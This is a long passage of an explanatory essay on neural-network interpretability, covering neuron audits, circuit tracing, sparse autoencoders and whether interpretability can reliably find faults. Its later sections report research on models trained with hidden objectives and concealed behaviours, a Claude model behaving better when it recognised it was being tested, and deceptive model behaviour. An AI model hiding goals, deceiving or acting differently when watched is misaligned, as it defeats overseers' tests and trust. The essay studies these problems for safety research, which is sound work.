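Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its neuron *poles* have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Activations in the small networks above can't go below zero, but those in most recent language models can, because each neuron multiplies two sums. The first sum, the gate, passes through a function that keeps large positive values almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The second can have either sign. If the gate's sum is 3, the function turns it into 2.86, so a second sum of 2 gives an activation of 5.7, and a second sum of −2 gives −5.7. The neuron adds its output direction to the model's running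 total when its activation is positive and subtracts it when its activation is negative, so the two poles can have quite different effects.

Studying poles separately is reasonable, but counting poles makes a network look easier to interpret than counting neurons does. If 90% of poles had a single function, and a neuron's two poles were independent, both poles would have a single function in only 81% of neurons. Even in those neurons, the two poles might have different functions.

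Cammarata also revisited GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, Hindustan Times reports. The main uncertainty is what he counted as one meaning, since the margin of error for a sample that size is about four percentage points, far smaller than the gap between 70% and 1.7%.

| Audit | Result | Counted | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
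| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | 1.7% | Neurons | GPT-4's explanation predicts activations with a score above 0.7 |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | About 70% of 500 | Neurons | Cammarata and his tools find one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | About 90% | Poles | One main job, with related offshoots allowed |

The first two audits use the same model, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% can't come from better networks. It comes from better tools, a more lenient criterion, or both, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. The third audit differs from the second in both the model it uses and what it counts. *I Can See Everything*, a mostly admiring commentary on the essay, also warns that interpretability did not jump from 1.7% to 90% on any single measure. A fair comparison would rerun the 2023 test on GPT-2 XL with the same threshold of 0.7 and a modern model in place of GPT-4.

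Cammarata acknowledges most of this. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the exact percentage depends on how closely related two things must be to count as one, and on how weak an activation the auditor considers. At low strengths, a neuron for the Titanic also responds to other voyages and to steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds to MAGA hats. He removed the score at one point but restored it because early reviewers felt lost without a rough number. In the sets he has examined more closely, looking only at strong activations, he puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%, though he says these samples are small.

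He also gives reasons to think that tools still make neurons look less interpretable than they are. The Titanic neuron seemed to have some unrelated functions until he noticed that it was often predicting the word "boat". The tool had analyzed only the preceding text, so it missed this. Another neuron responded to "pr", to strings of encoded characters in web addresses, and to some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses, he found that they contained "pr" words, and the Bengali also fitted the pattern when he translated it. Both are cases where he found an explanation, so they may not be typical.

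### Replies to the essay

The most excited replies came from outside interpretability research. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought people might remember the essay as "a major moment in scientific history" and hoped that alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, could now become a normal science. *I Can See Everything* quotes an observer as saying that OpenAI staff from other fields were treating the essay as a second coming, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, were calling it fine.

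Neel Nanda, who led the work on the clock-arithmetic network and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, gave the most specific criticism. IBTimes UK reports that he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. (He also worries that neurons which are harmless alone may mean something else in combination.)

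Nanda is right about the definition if the aim is to predict what a neuron will do. Someone who knows only that a neuron detects "iy" won't expect it to respond to "do it yourself", even if the connection seems natural afterwards. She needs a full list of what the neuron responds to, just as she would if the items were unrelated. Cammarata is making a different claim, about why things share a neuron. He thinks hardly anything in interpretability depends on whether two closely related idioms count as one meaning or two. That seems fair too, but it means the 90% figure should get less weight than most of the coverage gave it.

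The essay seems to challenge Yudkowsky's phrase about inscrutable matrices most directly, and he answered with his parable. *I Can See Everything* reads him as having become slightly less pessimistic. His view doesn't depend heavily on superposition, since even if every neuron in a model were readable, nobody might understand the model well enough to control it.

Cammarata thinks that each neuron researchers explain makes its neighbours easier to understand, as in a crossword, because it limits what they could be doing. He suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than picking out a vague concept such as deception from among unexplained neurons. He also raises the idea that reading neurons may be most of what researchers need, but labels it highly speculative.

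### What later papers found

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper Cammarata had promised, came out on 10 November 2026. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer model than the one in the essay's audit. The model is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. Cammarata is one of the paper's five authors, all of whom work at Goodfire, so it is not an independent check. Its analysis is more careful than the essay's, though, and includes proper tests.

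To test whether most activations matter, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts to zero on every token. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, so a reader can ignore most of a neuron's weak activity most of the time. Next, the researchers traced which earlier neurons activate each neuron and which later ones use its output. They then grouped each neuron's strong activations into *modes*, according to the computation they belong to. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. One exception responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes, which shows how hard it can be to decide whether two meanings are related.

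Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, and the researchers tested the descriptions on another model:

- A judge that saw only the description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- When the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.
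- From the descriptions, the models could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last result is the most impressive, because a vague description could hardly produce a record-breaking example. The first is weaker than it sounds, because most random text has nothing to do with any particular neuron and is fairly easy to tell apart from text that activates it. If a neuron responds strongly to 10 passages in 10,000 and the judge wrongly picks out 5% of the others, the judge would raise about 500 false alarms to find the 10 real cases. The descriptions can also list several meanings, so good scores don't show that those meanings are related. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, and they claim only that a short description covers the firings that matter.

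Researchers outside Goodfire had independently reached similar conclusions. Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computations can be described using as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. If so, autoencoders no longer have the advantage of needing fewer units, and neurons have the advantage of being part of the model rather than an approximation of it.

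Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta, is active for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it adds the name "John", which an automatic description of its inputs had omitted. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Cammarata makes a similar point when he says he now thinks of neurons as control flow, the part of a program that decides what runs next, rather than as nouns.

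This is good evidence that neurons are less messy than they look from the input side. Shone did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that did most to popularise sparse autoencoders. The work doesn't directly test the 90% figure, because a neuron can add one clear thing to the output even if nobody can summarise what activates it.

The critical reply with the most data is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), who points out that the sparsity results of Tigges and colleagues all come from one model, and measures 23 others. inneratom-ai measured the share of its neurons each model has to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Goodfire's model needed 7.8% of the neurons in its active experts. In Gemma 3, a family of ordinary models from Google, the smallest needed 37.9% and the largest 21.5%. The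 share falls as models grow, as optimists would hope, but the largest Gemma still needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, because it has so many more. Even if all those neurons were easy to read, a person following one step of a larger model would have more of them to read.

None of these papers repeats the audit of Qwen3-32B. In a close replication, researchers outside Goodfire would draw a new random sample of the model's neurons, define in advance what counts as one job, and check whether they also get about 90%.

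### How to tell the two hypotheses apart

Such an audit would show whether neurons are readable, but it might not settle why different things activate the same neuron. A describer who is good enough at finding connections will find them whether or not the network uses them. To control for this, researchers could mix in fake neurons. They would take examples that strongly activate two random neurons, present them as if they came from one, and ask the same people or AI agents for a description. If the describers find one main job in 90% of real neurons and 10% of fakes, the meanings in real neurons probably do belong together. If they find one in 80% of the fakes, most of the result is due to the describers' ingenuity.

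A better test would be to train the same network several times from different random starting weights. If superposition is right, a network can combine its features in many almost equally good ways, so a feature's partners should change from one run to the next. A feature with 1,000 equally likely possible partners would get the same one again about once in 1,000 runs. If recursive generalization is right, the partners should mostly stay the same, because "diy" and "do it yourself" are related whatever the starting weights.

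Superposition works best for features that seldom appear together, so some pairs should recur for that reason alone. To account for this, the researchers would need to compare related pairs with unrelated pairs that are equally rare. It would also help to track neurons during training to see whether each new meaning starts from an old one.

The two hypotheses also differ on what later neurons do. If a feature is stored across several neurons that mostly mean other things, some later neurons should read that combination and behave differently when researchers remove it. Researchers could test this on the extra curve detectors in InceptionV1, which sparse autoencoders found in combinations of neurons and not in single ones. A few clear cases would show that superposition happens, and Cammarata would then have to argue only that it is rare. He already allows for exceptions, saying that networks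 use one learning principle "if not everywhere, then nearly enough" for it not to matter. He may need that allowance, because earlier researchers using probes on language models found clean examples of both readable neurons and superposition.

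## Whether readable parts add up to an account of the whole

If researchers correctly labeled every neuron in a model, they would know what each one responds to, but they might still not know what the model does, because that also depends on how the neurons affect one another. In the first small network, for example, h₁ is the sum of the inputs and h₂ is the amount by which the sum exceeds 1. The network can compute three different functions with these same two neurons, depending on the weights into the output.

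| Output | No input on | One input on | Both inputs on | What the network detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ − 2h₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | Exactly one input |
| h₁ − h₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | At least one input |
| h₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | Both inputs |

A list of labels would be the same for all three networks. In a 2024 update from Anthropic, a researcher recalled having once ranked superposition as the field's most important problem, perhaps followed by the problem of turning understandable pieces of a very large model into an understanding of the whole.

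### Neurons that matter only in combination

Cammarata's essay brought this second problem into the news. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. He thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, also reports that Potts considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier.

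Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so both could be right. Cammarata counts neuron poles with one main job, and someone could name all those jobs without knowing how the neurons work together. Researchers have no agreed way to measure how much of a model they understand, so Hilton probably meant "almost nothing" rather than a precise amount.

Nanda's objection is that neurons that look harmless separately could be dangerous in combination. Hindustan Times reports his worry that a neuron that detects pointed objects and one that represents socks could be part of a plan to take over the world when they fire together. The example is deliberately silly, but the number of combinations is a serious problem. The 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL form about 47 billion pairs. Checking one pair per second would take a person about 1,500 years, and a dangerous combination might involve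 thirty neurons instead of two.

A defender of neurons could answer that a combination matters only if something later in the network responds to it. If one later neuron fires only when "pointed objects" and "socks" are both active, its label should describe the combination. This answer works when a single neuron responds, but not when hundreds of later neurons each respond slightly. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata accepts that how much combinations matter is an open question.

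Some of a model's behaviour may not correspond to any single part of it. Dennett described a chess program that, according to the designer of a rival program, "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description helped predict how the program played, but the program contained no explicit rule to do this. The habit came from many other rules working together. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a post by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, challenges the assumption that features can account for everything a model does.

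If deception in a language model is like the queen habit, developers won't find a single part to remove. Hyperdimensional raises the possibility that, with much better interpretability, developers could simply deactivate the parts responsible for cheating and deceiving. Cammarata, quoted in *I Can See Everything*, is more cautious. He expects deception to depend on smaller building blocks that researchers will have to examine first.

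### Tracing one answer through a model

In 2025, Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method that connects features into an explanation of a single answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe it in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One of their prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude correctly completes with "Austin". The answer alone doesn't show whether Claude memorised a link between Dallas and Austin or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

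The researchers first build a *replacement model*. A transformer alternates attention, which moves information between words, with blocks of neurons. The researchers keep the attention and replace the neurons with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features are easier to read. Each feature takes its input from the model's running total at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and every later one. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. In tests on a smaller, 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time.

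They then correct the replacement for the prompt they want to explain. They copy the attention patterns from the original model's run and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the real neurons. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as Claude on this prompt. Nobody can say what the error terms mean, but their size shows how much the features have failed to explain.

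Next, the researchers draw an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how much each feature contributed to the others and to the answer. Because they have fixed the attention patterns, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from its sources. Each contribution is the source's strength multiplied by the weight that connects it to the feature. Suppose a "Dallas" feature with a strength of 3 and a weight of 2 contributes 6 to a "Texas" feature, a "state" feature contributes 2, and the error terms contribute another 2. The graph would then explain 80% of the total input of 10.

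The full graph is too big to read, so the researchers remove the features that contribute least to the answer. This typically leaves about a tenth of them and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. The researchers then manually group features with similar meanings. In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut to "Austin" that bypasses the Texas features, so Claude seems to use both methods at once.

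So far, the graph describes the replacement, which might work differently from Claude. The last step is to intervene in Claude itself. In O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, Ameisen compares this to finding out how a mouse works: researchers guess what a part does, turn it off, and see whether the behaviour stops. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced the capital of California, so this is strong evidence that the Texas step affects the answer. (Simply asking the model would be less reliable, since Claude has given a false account of how it adds two numbers.)

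The researchers got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even these successes capture only a small part of what the model does. Explaining a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they cannot explain why the model attended to one word rather than another, even when that is the important step.

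Arora and colleagues traced circuits through ordinary neurons instead and also found two-step recall. Small groups of neurons carried out steps such as going from a city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the answer. This makes it much less likely that two-step recall is an illusion created by a replacement model. In another test, about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject. Tracing neurons could also take less computation, because transcoders are large. The one trained for Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* has 589,824 features, while GPT-2 Small, the model it was trained on, has only 36,864 neurons.

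### Other ways to divide up a network

Researchers can also train a network so that its circuits are easier to find. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on computer code and forced most of their weights to be zero, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. They then looked for the smallest circuit in each model that could do a simple task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

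In one task, the model had to close a quotation with the right mark, single or double. An early neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, attention uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where the model has to choose the closing mark. The whole method can be described in a few sentences, and every step is visible in the weights.

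Another circuit tracked how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. Understanding the circuit let the researchers predict that a long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake, and the model made that mistake when they tested longer lists. But the method relies on sparse models, which need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability, and the largest models are already very costly to train.

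Parameter decomposition divides a trained network's weights, rather than its activations, into components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be simple, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey at Goodfire search for such components partly by randomly removing ones that seem unnecessary and checking that the output stays the same.

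The pentagon network, which stores five features in two hidden units, shows what Bushnaq and colleagues are looking for. Both hidden units look polysemantic, but each component contains only the weights that store and recover one feature, and the five components add up to the full set of weights. When only the first feature is on, its component gives the right output without the other four. Bushnaq and colleagues recovered the known components of several small networks like this, which shows that their method can find the right answer when there is one to check against. Finding it in a large language model is much harder.

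Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, doesn't expect any single method to work best for every part of a model. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he thinks neurons are already fairly easy to study and that parameter decomposition will be useful for attention. For a model's running total, he favours methods that look for groups of directions. In an image model, for example, "rabbit" may take up several dimensions, with ears in one place and faces in another. Listing these as separate features would leave out how they are related.

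The best units may also depend on the network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the most important neurons in AlexNet with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The principal components explained more of the network, and people in a user study found them easier to interpret. The study shows that even the most important neurons can leave much of the network unexplained, though Cammarata could reply that AlexNet is an old design and that he has seen newer designs make neurons cleaner.

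Researchers might be able to understand much of a model's reasoning without following every part. The "global workspace" study by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) shares its name with the psychologist Bernard Baars's theory of consciousness, in which many specialised brain processes work separately and a shared workspace makes a small amount of information available to all of them. If a language model has something similar, researchers could start with the information in that workspace, though they would still miss whatever happened outside it.

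### Faithful, complete and minimal

An account of a circuit can look convincing and still be wrong, so researchers need tests. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations that describe causes inside the model and that evidence could prove false. They use the term *explanatory faithfulness* for how well an explanation fits a model. In practice, researchers often test only whether a circuit gives the same output as the whole network when they disable everything else.

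Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023) used this test and two others in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Suppose neurons A and B are both active in a network that answers 1 if at least one of them is active. A circuit that contains only A passes the test of *faithfulness*, because it still answers 1. To test *completeness*, researchers remove the same part from the circuit and from the whole network, and compare the results. Without A, the circuit answers 0 but the whole network still answers 1 because of B, so the circuit is incomplete.

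*Minimality* means that the circuit has no useless parts. If the circuit contains both A and B, removing A alone changes nothing, so A may look useless. But A matters once B is gone, and Wang and colleagues count that as a use. (By the stricter definition that Adolfi and colleagues use, A and B together are not minimal, because either is enough.)

Wang and colleagues applied the tests to a circuit in GPT-2 Small that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The circuit has 26 attention heads, components that move information between words. Some detect that John appears twice, others direct attention away from him, and the last ones copy the remaining name, "Mary". The circuit alone reproduced 87% of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one.

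Removing the heads that copy the name should have ruined the model's preference for it, but the preference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little until then, began copying the name instead. The researchers added these backup heads to the circuit. Even after that, when they searched for the most damaging sets of heads to remove, they found some whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model quite differently. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so finding similar effects for a few random ones is weak evidence that a circuit is complete.

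The explanation of a circuit may be wrong even if the circuit passes all three tests, because the tests show which parts matter but not what they compute. The two exclusive-or networks, for example, give the same four answers by different methods, so someone who looked only at those answers could attribute the wrong algorithm to the right circuit. The evidence is better when researchers use an explanation to predict the effect of a change, as Anthropic did with Sacramento and OpenAI did with long lists. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for evaluating such explanations along five dimensions, and they list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks.

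### Small errors across many layers

Small errors in explaining each part of a model can compound into a large error in explaining the whole. If researchers explain each layer of a 60-layer model with 95% fidelity, and the errors are independent, the fidelity of the full explanation is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%.

| Fidelity of each layer's explanation | After 10 layers | After 60 layers |
|---|---|---|
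| 95% | 60% | 5% |
| 99% | 90% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 94% |

Real errors need not behave like this. The calculation assumes that each layer depends entirely on the one before, but each transformer layer adds to a running total that also carries earlier information forward. A later layer may be unaffected by a mistake or may correct it. Many small errors can also do little harm, as Tigges and colleagues found when they removed a model's weak activations and its loss rose only slightly.

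The errors may also be correlated. If the explanations of every layer failed on the same unusual 5% of inputs, they would all be right on the other 95%. This would be much better on average than independent errors, but it may be worse for safety, because the failures would be concentrated in the unusual cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott. Those failures could be missed if they raised the average loss only slightly.

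Other errors grow, because a small mistake can change the model's next word, which then becomes part of the input for every later word. If an imitation produced the same token as the original 99% of the time, with independent errors, it would reproduce a 500-token answer exactly less than 1% of the time. Many differences would be harmless, such as "big" instead of "large", but one might be a missing "not", which would reverse the meaning of a sentence.

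The calculation suggests a better test of neuron descriptions. Tigges and colleagues replaced a single neuron's activations with predictions from its description. Researchers could instead replace the activations of a growing share of the neurons simultaneously and see how quickly the model gets worse. If the model still worked with nearly all of them replaced, the descriptions would come close to an account of the whole.

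### Whether it gets easier as the map fills in

If Cammarata's comparison with a crossword is right, understanding a network should get easier as researchers explain more of its neurons. He also expects size to help, because larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. *I Can See Everything* quotes his description of a neuron that tracks the sense of righteousness when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative. A neuron that specific is probably harder to misidentify than one that responds to shopping in general.

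Some evidence suggests that explanations can be reused. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that it used many of the same features for smallness and for opposites in all three languages. Other features then put the answer into the right language. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Researchers who understand the shared features in English therefore know part of how the model works in French.

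But reusing parts doesn't make it easy to explain how they combine, and larger models have more active neurons to combine, as inneratom-ai found in Gemma. The crossword comparison also assumes there is one right solution. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* notes that different teams mapping the same model have reported different results. If the parts come from a second network trained to find features, two teams may not even have the same parts. Everyone who studies a model has the same neurons, which is a good reason to prefer them where they work.

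A wrong label for one neuron could also lead researchers to mislabel its neighbours to make them fit, though a contradiction might instead expose the first mistake. Researchers could test which happens more often by asking AI agents to describe the same neurons twice, once without and once with descriptions of the neighbouring neurons. If Cammarata is right, the second set of descriptions should predict the model's behaviour better, and the advantage should grow as researchers explain more of the network.

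## How much understanding is enough to rely on a system

An incomplete account of a language model can still be useful, but how complete it has to be depends on what people want to use it for. They may be able to find a fault while understanding very little of the model, but showing that the model has no such fault can require understanding nearly all of it.

For example, suppose the first small network has a third hidden neuron, h₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 3), and its output is h₁ − 2h₂ + 5h₃. The new neuron stays at zero on all four rows of the table, so a researcher who understands only h₁ and h₂ can explain every output seen so far. She might repeat the earlier proof that the output never exceeds 1. But when both inputs are 2, h₁ is 4, h₂ is 3 and h₃ is 1, so the output is 4 − 6 + 5 = 3. A colleague who didn't know what h₁ and h₂ were for could still have found this fault by working out what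 activates h₃ and running the network on such an input.

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* makes the same point about the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Someone who knows how an early curve detector activates a later one still cannot guarantee that the later one will respond, because an unexamined neuron might cancel the signal. Researchers usually assume that no such neuron exists, which is reasonable when they want to learn how the network works but not when they need a guarantee.

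In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers to pick the largest of several numbers and proved minimum levels of accuracy for them. Testing every input can also prove a model's accuracy, but even four numbers from 0 to 63 require 16,777,216 tests. A shorter proof has to use facts about how the model works, and the researchers found that shorter proofs seemed to need more mechanistic understanding. A proof about a language model would be harder still, partly because nobody can define a correct answer to every possible request.

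### Audits of models with planted faults

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran an exercise they called an auditing game. They trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams, who weren't told the objective, to investigate the model. The model had learned about supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Its objective was to do whatever those programs would supposedly score highly, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Barez and colleagues describe the exercise as a stand-in for detecting a hidden goal that nobody had planted.

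Three of the four teams found the objective. They had access to the model's weights and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, conversations with the model and searches of the data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

This is evidence that partial understanding can expose a fault, since none of the teams had a nearly full account of the model. It is weaker evidence for interpretability in particular, because the losing team lacked both the training data and the weights, and its failure doesn't show which of the two mattered. The teams also had good reason to expect a fault.

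A year later, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) reported a larger test in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit to it. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per audit, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right.

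| What the agent could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, and a second model that wrote many varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, and a change to the target's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools all worked from outside the model. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations, and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of model. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent. The agent sometimes neglected the tool, lost the evidence among irrelevant results, or failed to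 draw the right conclusion from it. A more capable auditor might get more from the same tools.

The comparison may also make the outside methods look better than they are. One reply to Nanda's 2025 essay on deceptive AI, discussed below, points out that companies put far more work into how a commercial model talks than researchers put into a test model. A commercial model's statements about itself may therefore be less revealing than a test model's, and its activations may be the better evidence.

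Neither exercise provides much evidence about whether auditors can prove that a fault is absent. Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark couldn't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. A real auditor with ten guesses would also have nobody to tell them which, if any, were right.

If one model in ten has a hidden fault and an audit never raises a false alarm, the chance that a model has a fault despite passing the audit depends on the share of faults the audit catches.

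| Faults the audit catches | Chance of a fault after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 35.5% | 6.7% |
| 58% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

An audit that catches 58% of faults is well worth having for finding them, but when it finds nothing, it reduces the risk of a fault by only about half. Researchers can measure the catch rate only on faults they planted themselves, because nobody has a collection of models with naturally occurring hidden goals to test it on.

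### A safety test that models could recognise

Developers have started to use analysis of a model's internals when they decide what to say about a new model. They publish the results in a system card, a report on the model's abilities, tests and risks. The clearest case is Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Nanda's team at Google DeepMind describes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

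When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. However, the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it noticed one. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activations that represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this direction (called a steering vector), the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases.

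The analysis showed that the 0% score partly reflected how well the model recognised the tests, so it was weaker evidence of good behaviour than it would otherwise have seemed. The true rate could still differ from 8%, because the change only partially suppressed the model's awareness of being tested and might have disturbed the model in other ways. Lindsey's team needed to know only where the model represented its recognition of a test, not how it recognised one. The method was also simple, and sparse autoencoders did no better than steering, despite years of research on them.

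Lindsey's team also helped audit Claude Opus 4.5, and one question was why the model was sometimes deceptive. Such investigations usually start from behaviour that someone has already noticed or suspects, so they are better at explaining known problems than at showing that no others exist.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Sparse autoencoders had disappointed researchers before the steering result. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared them with linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations, as logistic regression does.

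The task was to detect whether a user wanted help with something harmful. The researchers trained the classifiers on activations from Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small Google model, using 4,046 requests. They tested them on 3,850 requests from other sources, including disguised harmful requests and harmless ones that only looked harmful. They expected the classifier that used autoencoder features to do better on these unfamiliar requests, because relying on only a few readable features should give it less chance to learn coincidences in the training data.

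Instead, the linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar requests and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature didn't fit even the training data well. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

The researchers also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. These probes lost about 0.002 of AUC on familiar requests, but 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder evidently discarded information that mattered mostly for unfamiliar requests. This is a serious weakness for anyone trying to show that a model has no fault, because examining only the features won't reveal what the autoencoder left out.

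Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, or the autoencoder may have failed to learn it. They decided to put fundamental research on sparse autoencoders aside for now, though they don't consider them useless. In an early version of the experiment, they had seen from the features that only the harmless requests included questions, so a classifier could have scored well by looking for question marks. This is the same kind of problem as the asthma pattern, and the researchers doubt they would have noticed it from linear probes alone. They corrected the data before the final comparison, which helped the probes too.

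Other comparisons mostly agree. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025) found that autoencoder features occasionally beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to those methods brought no consistent improvement. Simpler methods could also find misleading patterns in data. The study wasn't fully independent of Google DeepMind, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote it. Apollo Research, a separate organisation, found that linear probes beat autoencoder features at detecting deceptive behaviour. Anthropic, however, found a slight advantage for the features in detecting biology-related misuse. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known, and they recovered only 9% of those features.

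The linear probe's success has limits too. In the position paper that proposed judging methods by their predictions, a probe did no better than chance on unfamiliar data, so a probe's success depends heavily on the property and the test. A probe also needs examples of what it should detect. Nanda's team concluded that a labelled dataset works better for anything people can already name, while sparse autoencoders are good for discovering things that nobody thought to look for, which may well include a hidden objective.

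### Nanda's argument about reliability

Amodei's hope for a reliable "MRI scan" of AI rests partly on the argument that a clever, deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. Nanda used to believe this, but in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) he argues that it depends on a strict standard for tests of behaviour and a lenient one for interpretability.

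His objection is mainly about proving a negative. Researchers can find evidence that a model has a mechanism for deception, but if they find none, they may simply have missed it. He asks whether they would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to be sure. Current tools leave errors everywhere, and nobody knows what researchers are missing because of them. He suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he doubts that either interpretability or tests of behaviour will reach that level for an AI much cleverer than people.

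A commenter on Nanda's essay suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could build a system from the parts they understood and leave out the rest, along with any deception hidden in it. Another commenter agreed in principle, but knew of no explanation that accounted for more than 20 to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it was meant to explain. Later neuron descriptions by Tigges and colleagues repaired 73% of the damage in one test, though only for one neuron at a time. The proposal also works only if the deception is in the part nobody understands. Like the chess program's queen habit, deception could instead come from parts that researchers fully understand individually.

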